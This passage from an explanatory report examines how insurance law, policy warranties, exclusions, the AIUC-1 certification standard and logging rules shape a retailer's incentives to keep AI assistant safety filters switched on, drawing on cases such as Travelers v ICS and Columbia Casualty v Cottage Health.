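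The *Insurance Act 2015* bans that sentence in business policies, as an earlier act already did for consumer policies. Under section 10, a breach of warranty now only suspends cover until the policyholder remedies it. The retailer would therefore have cover for the June answer, but not for an answer the assistant gave in March while the filter was off. This would be true even if the customer mixed the cleaning products in April, because the suspension also applies to losses "attributable to something happening" during the breach.

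A late remedy can count too. The law firm CMS gives the example of a business that promises to fit a burglar alarm by a certain date but fits it late. The law can treat the breach as remedied because the risk of theft is now what both sides expected.

Section 11 applies to terms that tend to reduce a particular kind of loss, or losses at a particular place or time. The insurer cannot rely on a breach of such a term if the policyholder shows that the breach could not have increased the risk of the loss that happened. In the government's example, a flood damages a building whose windows had the wrong locks. The insurer should pay because the locks could not have affected the flood.

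This rule covers warranties, conditions precedent and exclusions, but not terms that define the risk as a whole, such as a ban on using a car commercially. Businesses can agree to give up much of this protection if the insurer makes that clear to them.

In the earlier dispute over a copied newspaper review, the jailbreak detector was in the wrong mode. If an English insurance policy had required blocking mode, the retailer could argue under section 11 that its breach could not have increased the risk of this copying. The Act applies only to insurance contracts, so a retailer relying on a provider's indemnity probably could not make that argument.

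The policyholder has the burden of proof, and according to the government's notes, the insurer does not have to show that the breach caused the loss. If the retailer had switched off a filter for dangerous advice and its assistant then gave such advice, the insurer could probably refuse to pay, even if the filter might well have missed that answer.

This gives the retailer a better incentive than either of the rules compared earlier. A working filter keeps its full value of $9,600 a year, because switching it off still puts cover at risk for every lawsuit of the kind it is meant to prevent. A filter for hateful text is worth nothing towards a copyright claim because it does nothing about copying, whereas it was worth $9,000 under a contract that withdraws all cover for any missing filter.

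The reform still leaves insurers with strong remedies. The Court of Appeal gave the first guidance on these parts of the Act in *Lonham v Scotbeef* in 2025, according to Buckingham and Proctor's *Court of Appeal landmark decision on the application of the Insurance Act*. D&S Storage had promised its insurer, Lonham, that it would trade on agreed terms and include certain conditions in its new contracts. It broke that promise and never put it right. As Keoghs' *Lonham Group Ltd v Scotbeef Limited [2025] EWCA Civ 203* explains, the court held that Lonham did not have to pay, so a claim by another company, Scotbeef, also failed. D&S was in liquidation by then, so whether Scotbeef got paid depended on the dispute between D&S and Lonham.

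### American rules on false answers and broken promises

In the United States, the rules differ by state. Under section 154 of the Illinois Insurance Code, a false statement in an application defeats a policy only if the applicant meant to deceive the insurer, or if the statement materially affected either the insurer's decision to accept the risk or the hazard it took on. New York's insurance law similarly lets a breach of warranty defeat a claim only if the breach materially increases the risk of loss. Nebraska's statute is more generous to policyholders, because the breach must exist at the time of the loss and contribute to it.

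The Illinois test concerns the insurer's decision when it sold the policy. If the retailer falsely said that it ran a jailbreak detector, and the insurer would have refused coverage had it known the truth, the insurer could cancel the policy even after a lawsuit that had nothing to do with jailbreaks. Under the Nebraska test, a broken promise to run the detector should not matter if the detector would have made no difference to the loss.

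The Nebraska rule is fairer to a retailer after a loss, but like the causal test in the earlier example, it gives the retailer less reason to keep the detector on beforehand.

### A login check that protected only the firewall

In 2022 a dispute arose in Illinois over a safety feature called multi-factor login. It requires a second proof of identity besides a password, such as a code from the user's phone, so a stolen password alone isn't enough to get in.

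International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer in Decatur, applied to the insurer Travelers for a cyber policy that March. ICS had already suffered a ransomware attack, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. The attackers got in with an administrator's username and password in December 2020. ICS told Travelers about the attack and said it had since improved its security. It also said, in a statement signed by its president, that it used multi-factor login for administrative or privileged access.

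The policy began on April 4, and in May ICS suffered another ransomware attack. According to Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022), Travelers investigated and concluded that ICS used multi-factor login only for its firewall, not for its server or anything else. On July 6, Travelers asked a federal court to cancel the policy and declare that it owed ICS nothing. It said it would not have sold the policy if it had known the truth, and that the false answer had materially affected its acceptance of the risk. The second claim closely follows the wording of the Illinois statute.

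On August 26, ICS and its insurer jointly asked the court to rescind the policy from its beginning, Insurance Journal reported. They agreed that the policy would not cover anyone for any past, present or future loss, and that each side would pay its own legal costs. No judge decided whether ICS had answered falsely or whether the question was clear enough.

The agreement left ICS with no policy at all, so it lost cover for much more than the one attack. If a thief had later tricked an employee into sending a payment, ICS could not have claimed for the loss under the policy, even though multi-factor login on a server would not have prevented it. Anyone with a claim against ICS over the attack also lost a possible source of payment.

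ICS's answer was partly true, since it did use the feature somewhere, and the same could easily happen with AI. A retailer might run a content filter on its website assistant but forget to add it to its phone app. Its manager could then answer yes to "Do you filter your assistant's output?" in good faith. Sections 10 and 11 of the English Act would not obviously protect the retailer, because they concern broken terms. A separate duty of fair presentation covers what a business tells its insurer before it buys a policy.

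### Factory settings at a hospital group

Columbia Casualty, a subsidiary of the insurer CNA, relied on more than a single false answer in its dispute with Cottage Health, a southern California hospital group. The facts come mostly from Columbia Casualty's *Complaint for Declaratory Judgment, Rescission and Reimbursement of Defense and Settlement Payments* (2016), so they are one side's allegations.

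Cottage's policy began on October 1, 2013. Between October 8 and December 2, the medical records of about 32,500 patients were open to anyone on the internet and easy to find through Google. Columbia alleged that a file server still had a factory setting that allowed anonymous access.

Patients sued, and Columbia paid $4.125 million to settle the case. It also spent more than $168,000 on legal defence and $860,000 on responding to the breach, for a total of more than $5.1 million. It paid while reserving the right to ask for the money back.

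When Cottage applied for the policy, it filled in a "Risk Control Self Assessment". It answered yes when asked whether it replaced factory default settings, installed security patches within 30 days, reassessed its risks every year and could detect unauthorised access. Columbia alleged that its investigation found the opposite. It said that some software was so old that patches no longer existed, that Cottage had no scanner for weaknesses, and that Cottage reviewed its security policies once every three years.

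Cottage had also said it required outside companies handling sensitive data to have enough money or insurance to cover a breach. According to Columbia, the contractor involved in this breach had neither. The contractor's lack of insurance could not have exposed the records, but it left nobody else to help pay the settlement.

The policy gave Columbia several grounds for refusing cover based on the answers in Cottage's application, including its tick beside the question about factory settings. A false answer made the policy void if it materially affected Columbia's acceptance of the risk, even if Cottage had not meant to deceive. Cottage also warranted, as a condition precedent to cover, that it would maintain every control listed in its application. An exclusion removed cover for any loss "in any way involving" a failure to implement those controls continuously.

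The exclusion had some sensible exceptions. It did not apply if an employee got around a control through carelessness, if an employee did so deliberately without Cottage's permission, or if Cottage replaced a control with one at least as effective. The last exception would solve the earlier problem of the retailer that kept the weaker of two filters to protect its cover.

But Columbia's separate condition, as the complaint quotes it, had no such exceptions. If a court enforced the condition as written, an insurer could refuse to pay a claim even when the exclusion did not apply to it.

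In a commentary on the case in Inside Privacy, lawyers who act for policyholders warned that this kind of wording could lead more widely to "post-loss underwriting", in which an insurer waits for a claim and then searches the application for mistakes. The insurer might then refuse to pay because of an innocent mistake, or one unrelated to the loss. The lawyers suggested that policyholders negotiate to let insurers cancel only for deliberate false statements about important facts.

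The courts spent years on procedure. Columbia first sued in May 2015, and a judge dismissed the case that July because the policy required the two sides to try mediation or arbitration first. The ruling did not address whether Columbia could rely on the exclusion (Business Insurance, 2015). Mediation failed in February 2016, and Columbia sued again in May. A federal judge then paused the second case because of a parallel one in state court. Columbia appealed, arguing that the pause was wrong (Sistrunk, 2017, *Data Breach Coverage Case Wrongly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*). Cottage replied that Columbia had no right to appeal the pause (Sistrunk, 2017, *Cyberattack Coverage Case Rightly Paused, 9th Circ. Told*).

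Columbia was still arguing about the pause in September 2017, nearly four years after the breach (Mealey's, 2017). It is unclear how the dispute ended, so the case does not prove that such an exclusion is enforceable.

Cottage also agreed to pay California $2 million over the 2013 breach and a second breach in 2015, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California reaches $2M settlement with Cottage Health System*. Columbia had already asked the federal court to declare that the policy did not cover regulatory penalties.

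### How often cyber insurance pays

Refused claims get more news coverage than most claims. Pain and Romanosky (2026), in *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance*, review the evidence for the Geneva Association, a research body whose members are the chief executives of insurance companies. They cite an analysis by the broker Willis Towers Watson of 4,650 cyber claims in more than 90 countries, which found that 92% of the potential losses customers reported fell within their cover. Separate data from the US, Canada and the UK suggest that payouts cover close to 70% of what an incident costs a small or medium-sized business.

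These figures give a rough estimate of q in the earlier formula, the chance that cover pays. If 92% of lawsuits were covered and the insurer paid 70% of their cost, the retailer could expect to recover about 64% of its losses. Its $8,000 filter would be worth about $8,580 a year, so the retailer would still run it.

AI claims may turn out quite differently, since insurers have paid few of them so far. The 92% figure also comes from a broker that earns money by arranging insurance. Still, it suggests that a typical business has little reason to think its cyber policy is worthless. The policy's effect on behaviour depends on whether the business knows which precautions its cover depends on, and whether it would have taken them anyway.

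### Whether companies bought more security

Several surveys suggest that insurers' requirements lead companies to buy security products. Pain and Romanosky report that 76% of companies in a 2024 survey by Sophos increased their security investment to apply for cyber insurance.

In Sophos' *76% of Companies Improved Their Cyber Defenses to Qualify for Cyber Insurance* (2024), 97% of companies with a cyber policy had invested in their defences to help with insurance. The 76% in the title is the share who said this investment enabled them to qualify. In addition, 67% said it got them a better price, and 30% said it got them better terms. The survey covered 5,000 IT and security leaders in 14 countries, according to Sophos' *Cyber Insurance and Cyber Defenses 2024* (2024).

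Pain and Romanosky also cite a survey by Delinea, a security company, in which about 96% of companies had bought at least one security product before an insurer approved them. In a survey for the insurer At-Bay, more than 70% of respondents considered cyber cover important or critical and said they had spent more on security in the past year.

These numbers are high, but the companies that reported them stand to gain from them. Sophos and Delinea sell the products that insurers ask for, and At-Bay sells the insurance. A more serious problem is that the Sophos percentages cover only companies that already had a policy. They exclude any business that spent heavily and was still refused, or that looked at the requirements and gave up.

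The surveys also can't show what the same companies would have done without insurance. A firm that had just read about a rival's ransomware attack might have bought the same products anyway, then mentioned insurance because the survey asked about it. Pain and Romanosky note that security budgets have grown more slowly in recent years, so insurers' requirements have at least not made spending grow ever faster.

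Individual cases make the effect more believable. Allianz refused to cover an airport that had weak backups, poor control over its suppliers and no multi-factor login for remote access. The insurer Resilience describes a veterinary medicine company whose immature security had limited the cover it could get. The company worked with Resilience to prioritise improvements, and added tools for detecting attacks and controlling powerful accounts. Because insurers selected them, these examples show only that a refusal or a limited offer can lead to changes.

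Free help seems to have less influence. Many policies include services such as security scans and advice, but 32.5% of respondents in one survey were unaware of any free risk management services in their policy, according to a 2024 report by the insurer QBE, cited by Pain and Romanosky. This is evidence about optional services more than about conditions, since a company can overlook a free scan but has to answer a question on the application form. Still, it suggests that many businesses don't read their policies closely.

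### Whether insurers check the answers

A company can qualify for insurance cover by improving its security, or by just stating on the application form that it meets the insurer's conditions. Which works better depends on what insurers check.

Pain and Romanosky describe a study of this by Dingchen Ning of the University of St. Gallen, who used data from one of the largest US insurance brokers on policies sold between 2019 and 2022. For 2021 and 2022, the data also included surveys in which companies assessed their own security, so Ning could separate companies that meant to apply for insurance from those that got it. Ning also had security scores from outside vendors, whose automated tools scan for open ports, known weaknesses and infections.

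The companies' own assessments helped predict which of them got insurance, but the outside scores did not, even though such scores can predict attacks to some extent. Insurers therefore seem to have relied more on what companies reported than on outside scans.

Prices did little to make up for this. Small companies' security scores from outside scans made no meaningful difference to their premiums, so a company with poor security would save little on its premium by improving it, at least as the scans measured it. Insurers limited their exposure mainly by capping how much cover they sold, especially to large companies.

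Small savings may not change behaviour. Pain and Romanosky describe a company that could save $10,000 on a policy that pays at most $100,000. If the required security work costs $100,000, the saving is far too small to matter. Our retailer's $5,400 discount works better only because its filter is cheap.

Ning's results are limited because they come from a single broker and because outside scores may have been available mainly to large insurers. Vendors also sometimes revise scores after an attack, which makes the scores less useful for choosing customers in advance. Some insurers now do more to check customers, for example by scanning their systems during the policy year or hiring specialists to try to break into them.

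But an external scan can check only systems that face the internet. To check an internal server like the one at ICS, the insurer usually needs the customer's cooperation, and some customers resist continuous monitoring because they worry that the findings will raise their premium or weaken a future claim. An insurer that asks for less information may win more customers, but it will have to accept more of their answers without checking them.

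### Whether the protection covered every system

Buying a safety feature is easier than applying it everywhere. ICS had only partly applied multi-factor login, but it would still have counted as a success in a survey of which businesses used the feature.

Attackers need only one way in. The cyber insurer Coalition found that 45% of its 2024 ransomware claims began with unauthorised access to a virtual private network, which lets employees connect to company systems from elsewhere. Another 18% began with remote desktop software, which lets someone control a computer from a distance. A company that protected only its email would have left open the routes that attackers used most often.

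Almost any company is likely to say yes if an insurer asks only whether it uses multi-factor login. The insurer learns more by asking separately about email, remote access, administrators' accounts and backups, and the person answering has to check each one. But ICS's application asked specifically about administrative and privileged access, and Travelers alleged that the answer was still wrong.

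Cottage promised to maintain its controls continuously, but its self-assessment described its security only on the day it applied. A company can meet a requirement in March, add a new server in June and forget to protect it. The insurer may find out only when somebody attacks the server.

### Whether losses fell

The hardest thing to show is that insurance conditions reduced losses. Pain and Romanosky state that firms with the security controls that insurers commonly recommend are much less likely to suffer a breach. Their main evidence is a 2025 study by the broker Marsh of controls that insurers use to judge risk. Marsh found that organisations that regularly tested their plans for responding to an attack were significantly less likely to have a breach-related insurance claim.

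This link is a good reason for caution, because a plan for what to do after an attack does not obviously prevent one. Rehearsing the plan might reveal weaknesses, or help staff contain a small incident before it leads to a claim. But companies that rehearse their plans probably also install updates promptly, train their employees and hire competent administrators. Some of the difference in claims is likely to come from those habits, so an insurer that forced a careless company to hold a rehearsal should expect a smaller benefit.

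The case for multi-factor login itself is stronger, because a stolen password is less useful when logging in also requires a second proof of identity. The Identity Theft Resource Center, an American organisation that helps victims of identity theft, counted six breaches in 2024 that each affected at least 100 million people, and judged that multi-factor login could have prevented four of them. This supports insurers' decision to require it, but doesn't show how many companies adopted it because an insurer asked.

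Comparing insured companies with uninsured ones is also misleading, and the bias can go either way. Insurers turn away some applicants with poor security, which makes their customers look safer than other companies. But Ning found that companies at higher risk were more likely to buy insurance, whether he measured risk by past incidents or by outside scores. That would make insured companies look less safe, even if insurers' conditions had improved security at every one of them.

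In a survey by the broker Howden, 35% of insured firms said that services before and after an incident improved their ability to respond to an attack, compared with 15% of uninsured firms. This survey has the same problem, because companies that care about their response to attacks may be the ones that buy insurance.

The median yearly loss from a cyber incident rose from $190,000 to nearly $3 million over about 15 years, but this does not prove that insurers' conditions failed. Attackers also became more capable, and companies moved more of their business online. Losses might have risen even faster without the conditions.

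A more convincing study would compare companies whose insurer had begun to require multi-factor login with similar companies whose insurer had not yet done so. It would check how many of each company's systems had the feature, then count attacks over the following years. Ning's study comes closest in one respect, because it looked at what happened after companies obtained insurance. It found no evidence that their security scores worsened or that they became more likely to suffer an incident. Insurers' conditions may have prevented moral hazard, or companies may have feared an attack enough to stay careful without them.

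## What insurers now ask of businesses that use AI

Our retailer may already be insured against some of its assistant's mistakes without having asked for it. General liability insurance, for example, pays when a customer gets hurt. If a policy like this doesn't mention AI, it may cover losses caused by an AI system. Insurers call this silent cover.

Most of insurers' exposure to AI agents comes from such policies, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026). The report explains how insurers could cover these agents. Its contributors include staff from insurers, brokers, universities and AI companies. The lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI underwriting and would gain if businesses bought separate cover for AI.

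Silent cover gives the retailer very little reason to run a filter, because an insurer that has never asked about the assistant cannot charge less for a safe one. It works like the unconditional cover in the earlier example, under which an $8,000 filter saved the retailer only $600 a year.

The retailer also can't be sure that silent cover would pay. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?*, a law firm's overview of the market, explains that cover usually depends on how the claimant frames the claim, and that one AI failure can lead to several kinds of claim. Chubb's *Insurance purchasing in the age of AI*, an insurer's guide from April 2026, lists professional liability insurance as the main cover for a claim by a customer who loses money because of a wrong answer, and media liability insurance as the best fit for a copyright claim. A retailer with only general liability and cyber policies might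 find that neither pays for a refund its assistant wrongly promised.

### Exclusions that ignore safety settings

Insurers have begun to remove AI from these older policies. The Insurance Services Office (ISO) writes standard forms that US insurers rely on heavily, and in January 2026 it introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Three of them differ in what they remove:

- CG 40 47 removes general liability cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation and some copyright claims over advertisements. This description comes from Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by an association of insurance agents.
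- CG 40 48, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for "Coverage B only", removes just the personal and advertising injury part.
- CG 35 08, the Insurance Services Office's *Exclusion* (2025) for products and completed work, removes bodily injury and property damage from a separate type of cover.

If the retailer's general liability policy included CG 40 47, the insurer would not pay the customer who mixed the cleaning products. If the policy had CG 40 48 instead, the insurer might still pay her but would not pay a rival shop that the assistant had defamed.

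The exclusions in CG 40 48 and CG 35 08 apply to harm "arising out of" generative AI, and neither makes an exception for a business that ran a filter or had an employee check the answers. CG 40 48 defines generative AI broadly enough to cover any trained model that can create text, images or code. Chubb advises buyers to ask whether "arising out of" wording excludes a claim in which AI was only one of several causes.

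Under a blanket exclusion, the retailer bears the whole loss again, so its filter is worth $6,000 a year, as it was with no insurance. That is ten times its value under silent cover, so the exclusion gives the retailer a general reason to be careful, and a $3,000 filter would now be worth running. But the exclusion doesn't reward any particular feature, because switching a filter on or off doesn't change the retailer's cover. If the exclusion applied only while the filter was off, running the filter would be a condition of cover, and the filter would be worth $9,600 a year.

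The exclusion has less effect on a judgment-proof retailer, and it leaves an injured customer with no insurer to collect from.

It is hard to tell how many businesses have lost cover. The broker Gallagher's *What construction companies should know* reports that the CG 40 47 exclusion is beginning to appear on policies. Several large insurers, including WR Berkley and Cincinnati Financial, have filed their own exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. But an insurer does not have to use an approved form, and may add it to only some customers' policies.

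The exclusions also vary by type of policy. Fenwick describes "absolute" AI exclusions in policies that cover company directors and employment claims, while cyber insurance remains the most stable source of cover. Jones Day (2026), another law firm, points out that existing policies may still cover some AI losses, such as the cost of a failed logistics platform.

### Early requests and dedicated policies

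A few companies, including Munich Re, Armilla and Testudo, sell insurance written for AI. Some of it is added to an existing policy, often with a lower payout limit. Standalone policies can cover invented answers, leaked data and copyright infringement, with limits of up to $50 million, according to Trout and colleagues. They describe these policies as expensive and often narrow, and consider the limits far too low for the largest businesses. However, $50 million would be ample for our retailer's $2 million lawsuit.

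Sellers of AI insurance expect the market to grow. Munich Re's head of AI insurance predicts that businesses will want to buy back the cover that exclusions remove. Rune Kvist of AIUC told Fortune (2025) that insuring AI agents would be mainstream within a few years. Fenwick's 2026 overview describes these products as at an early stage and not yet widely adopted.

Insurers are also only beginning to ask about safety features. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, interviewed Panos Leledakis, who runs a training academy for financial advisers. He had started to see insurers look for human review of AI-assisted messages to clients, limits on putting sensitive data into public models, and logs and audits of AI output. But he called the trend "directional rather than formalized" and could not confirm that AI governance was yet a standard or decisive test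 for cover.

Chubb's guide advises businesses to log and monitor AI use where feasible, put guardrails on answers that customers see, and restrict employees to approved AI tools, but it refers readers to their policies for the actual terms. It also suggests that businesses ask their insurer which controls against payment fraud it expects, such as calling back to confirm an instruction, and whether these will be warranties. The retailer should ask the same about its filters.

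### What AIUC-1 requires

The most detailed list of safety features linked to AI insurance is AIUC-1, a certification standard for AI agents that AIUC writes and maintains. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced that it was the first company covered by an insurance policy backed by the standard. According to ElevenLabs, AIUC-1 has 51 requirements and 130 controls (specific steps towards meeting a requirement), half mandatory and half optional.

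AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board in July 2026, includes the full text of that month's version of its standard. Each requirement has core controls, which a business "should" adopt, and many also have supplemental controls, which it "may" adopt.

The core controls include a content filter and limits on risky advice for harmful answers, and fact-checking and citations for invented ones. Trout and colleagues add that AIUC-1 prescribes grounding checks, so it suits a shop's AI assistant better than Microsoft's copyright list does. AIUC seems to care less about filtering customers' questions before they reach the model, because myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, an April 2026 copy of part of the standard, marks this as optional.

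Logging is mandatory, according to another page of the myctrl.tools copy. The business must record the system's inputs and outputs in enough detail to investigate an incident, control who can read the logs, and decide how long to keep them. Making the logs tamper-evident is only a supplemental control.

The standard also calls for outside testing at least every three months. Testers try to make the agent give harmful or invented answers, stray outside its job, or use its tools without permission. They also try to manipulate it with hostile messages.

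Human checks are mostly optional. AIUC lists flagging high-risk answers for human review and letting users intervene as optional requirements. Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental control, while the core controls for actions include approved lists of tools and caps on transactions. The retailer could therefore set a $100 limit on refunds without paying staff to approve them, which makes certification much cheaper.

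One requirement is that the business decide which changes need formal approval, including adding or removing guardrails, and name someone responsible for approving each. This could prevent many accidental lapses, such as an engineer changing the jailbreak detector without telling the legal department, because someone would at least have to sign off on the change.

The copyright requirement is weaker. Its core control is documenting the model provider's protections, such as an indemnity, and a filter for copied material only supplements those protections where they have gaps. A retailer could pass its audit by showing Microsoft's indemnity, then lose that cover because a detector was set to the wrong mode.

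### What happens when a feature lapses

A business that fails AIUC-1's tests or yearly audit can lose its certificate, but the effect on its insurance depends on the policy. AIUC-1 is a certification standard, not an insurance contract, so it doesn't set premiums or decide claims. The table separates policy wording from standards, advice and proposals.

| Source | What it is | Safety features named | Effect of switching one off |
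|---|---|---|---|
| ISO forms CG 40 48 and CG 35 08 | Policy wording | None | None; AI claims stay excluded |
| AIUC-1 | Certification standard | Filters, logs, quarterly tests, some optional human checks | Possible loss of the certificate |
| Chubb | Advice to buyers | Logs, guardrails, approved tools | Buyers should ask |
| Trout and colleagues | Proposal | Regular audits and tests of safeguards | Higher premium or non-renewal if the business doesn't fix the problem |

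Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of audits, with time between them to fix any faults. The penalties they propose would mostly affect the next year's cover, so a retailer that switched off its filter in March might pay more from January but could still claim for a lawsuit in June. These penalties are much gentler than the exclusion in Cottage Health's cyber policy.

A yearly audit, like an application form, records the settings on only one day. According to myctrl.tools, the typical evidence for an input filter is a screenshot of its configuration. Suppose an insurer gave the retailer a discount for its $8,000 filter but checked the settings only in January. The retailer could run the filter for just that month, for about $670, and collect the discount for the whole year. Quarterly tests make this harder, but the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser warns that the certificate reflects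 only the annual audit. He tells buyers to ask for evidence from the latest quarterly retest.

The audit may also not cover the settings the retailer uses. If the retailer rents a certified agent and loosens its filters, the seller's certificate reveals little about the assistant that customers use. AIUC similarly argues that a provider's certificate does not show that a bank's particular use is properly configured.

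### Pricing a filter by how well it works

A better arrangement would charge the retailer according to its actual risk. Trout and colleagues propose this formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × shared risk) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is how often incidents happen per unit of use, and exposure is how much the business uses the system. The next two factors adjust for the system's design and the industry it is used in. Shared risk is the chance that one fault causes losses for many customers at once.

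With the earlier figures, the insurer expects to pay $9,000 a year if the retailer's filter is off and $3,600 if it is on. If the insurer keeps a third of each premium and the adjustment factors are all 1, it would charge $13,500 without the filter and $5,400 with it. The $8,100 discount, plus the $600 the filter saves the retailer directly, exceeds the filter's $8,000 cost, so the retailer switches it on.

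Real discounts are smaller. Trout and colleagues report that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security, and nuclear insurers offer up to about 40% off based on engineering reports. A 25% discount on $13,500 is $3,375, which would bring the filter's total value to $3,975. The retailer would leave the filter off, and would have less reason to run it than if its policy excluded AI. The cyber discount also rewards several precautions at once, so the retailer would get only part of it for a single feature.

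The probability of an incident is the hardest figure to find, because insurers have few AI claims to learn from. Trout and colleagues propose estimating it by testing each customer's system. Performance tests measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, such as how many refund questions it answers wrongly. In red teaming, testers attack the system to find the worst thing they can make it do.

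Their report contrasts two things an insurer might ask about an agent, whether it has any safeguard against jailbreaks and how many standard attacks succeed against it. In the earlier example, a useless filter was worth $9,000 a year under a contract that only required the retailer to have one. If the premium depended on test results, that filter would earn no discount, and the retailer would want to know whether it worked before buying it. A rival company's better filter would earn a discount, so the retailer would no longer have to keep the worse one to protect its cover.

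### Monitoring settings through the model provider

Testing every shop's AI assistant by hand would cost more than many small policies bring in, so Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers work with model providers, which already have much of the information. A provider could report whether a customer's content filter is on, how often it blocks requests, which model version is running, and whether human approval steps happen as planned.

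This would solve the problem of the January screenshot. An insurer could reduce the discount for each month the filter was off, or warn the retailer that an engineer had changed a setting. The warning may be more useful, because the retailer could correct the setting before anyone sued.

Businesses would have to agree to such reporting, and some might refuse. A provider also has an interest in the data. If it had promised to cover copyright claims, it could use the same report that earned the retailer a discount as grounds to refuse a claim.

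Insurers could improve settings because they pay when a filter fails and, unlike any single retailer, can compare many customers. Trout and colleagues cite a German survey in which insured businesses' cyber losses rose by about 70% over four years, while losses across the economy rose by 250%. They partly credit insurers' security requirements and advice for the better results in cyber insurance, though more careful firms may also be more likely to buy cover or qualify for it.

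### Why insurers may not ask for better settings

Insurers don't yet know which AI safety features prevent claims. Trout and colleagues describe learning this as part of the market's first stage. Early claims may also point to unexpected precautions. According to Andrews, the cyber insurer Coalition found that 5% of web privacy claims involved chatbots. The claimants in those cases typically argued that the chatbot's opening message should have told visitors the conversation was being recorded. Adding that notice might have prevented those claims, which a content filter would not have done.

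AI systems also change faster than insurance policies do. A yearly policy may span several versions of a model, and a filter that passed its test in January may face new kinds of attack by June. AIUC revises its standard every quarter for this reason, so the retailer has to keep checking what it must do.

Insurers face a larger problem when many policyholders use the same models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for more than 80% of the market for business access to models, so one faulty update could affect thousands of policyholders on the same day. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 shops like ours, all running the filter. In a normal year it expects two lawsuits and pays about $3.6 million. If a bad update led to lawsuits against 100 of the shops, it would owe about $180 million.

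Trout and colleagues suggest that insurers exclude losses caused by failures in the underlying model, including invented answers. That would keep the insurer solvent, but it could also remove cover for the loss our retailer is most likely to suffer. If the assistant invented a refund policy, the insurer would pay only if the fault lay in how the retailer had set up the system. The retailer might then have to blame its own configuration to get its insurer to pay, while telling the customer's lawyer that it had configured everything carefully. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that this exclusion would be unworkable without detailed logs, which are often the only way to tell a model's error from a configuration error.

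Competition may weaken the terms insurers set. Suppose one insurer requires a filter and quarterly tests, and another asks only three questions on a form. If each covers 200 shops, the stricter insurer should expect about two lawsuits every five years and the laxer one about five. That difference could take many years to show in their accounts, and until then the laxer insurer would be easier to buy from.

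A shared standard could help by setting a minimum that insurers are reluctant to go below. Trout and colleagues also propose that reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, encourage or require certain minimum controls. An insurer that needed reinsurance would then find it harder to win customers by dropping those controls, though reinsurers compete for business too.

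## Why records can protect a deployer and also expose it

If cover comes with conditions, the retailer has to be able to prove it met them. Suppose the assistant copied the newspaper's vacuum cleaner review in an answer on June 3, and the newspaper complains in November. The retailer's settings page shows both of Microsoft's filters in blocking mode, but this doesn't prove they were in that mode on June 3, because an engineer could have switched them back on in August.

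### What a useful log holds

The retailer needs a record that ties the settings to the disputed answer. A useful log entry would include:

- the shopper's question, the assistant's answer and the time
- the versions of the model and of the retailer's instructions to it
- the filters that were on, with their modes and thresholds
- each filter's result, including any failure to run
- the name of any employee who approved an action, and what that employee saw

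A plain chat transcript contains only the first of these. The filter's result matters as well as its setting, because Microsoft lets requests through when its filtering system is down. A retailer that recorded only the setting could not tell whether the check had missed the review or had never run.

The retailer can number each version of its settings, keep a history of who changed what, and record the version number in each entry instead of copying the whole configuration. If the entry for the June 3 answer lists version 14, and version 14 had the jailbreak detector in blocking mode, the retailer can prove that the detector was set to block at the time.

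Approval records can also count against the retailer. If one employee approved 300 refunds in an hour, the log shows that a human check existed, but it also suggests that the employee wasn't reading the requests.

### Records that contracts and laws require

AWS will honour its copyright indemnity only if the customer keeps and provides enough records to judge whether the customer qualifies. The terms don't list those records, but one exclusion suggests what they might include. AWS doesn't cover claims that arise from infringing material the customer supplied, so it may want to know whether the newspaper's review was in the question or in the retailer's documents. A record of filter settings wouldn't show this. Because AWS's logging is off by default, a retailer could switch on every filter and still lack the records it needs.

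Besides the saved test report, Microsoft expects proof that the customer met its other requirements, but it doesn't prescribe a particular kind of log.

The earlier figures give a rough value for this proof. The $8,000 filter was worth $9,600 a year if cover paid nine times in ten. Suppose that without records the retailer failed to prove its settings so often that cover paid only half the time. The filter would then be worth $8,000 a year, which is what it costs, and good records would be worth the remaining $1,600.

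Article 26 of the EU's AI Act requires a business that uses a high-risk system to keep the system's automatically generated logs for at least six months, regardless of its contracts. This applies only to logs the business controls, and data protection law can change the period. The duty would cover a tool the retailer used to rank job applicants, but not the shop assistant.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Even once the duties apply, the six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short to help in a dispute. An employer that deleted its logs as soon as the rules allowed might have none left when a rejected applicant sued.

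### When the log never existed

The EU's new product liability directive gives an injured person a way to obtain a company's records. If she presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

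This presumption probably would not apply to a log that nobody created, because the company doesn't have it at its disposal. A court can make a company compile a new document from data it holds, but it can't recover a conversation that nobody stored. On this reading, a retailer gains something by leaving its logging off.

Two other rules reduce that gain. A court must also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product that cannot log its operation although the law requires it to. A high-risk AI system with no logging could fall under this rule, but an ordinary AI shop assistant would not, because the law doesn't require it to keep logs.

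The other rule helps a claimant who faces excessive difficulty proving her case, particularly because the technology is complex. If she shows that a defect is likely, the court must presume it, and it can presume the causal link in the same way.

The retailer may rebut these presumptions, but it needs evidence. Suppose the customer who mixed the cleaning products has a screenshot of the assistant's advice. Without a log, the retailer would struggle to show that she had altered the screenshot or left out a warning from earlier in the conversation.

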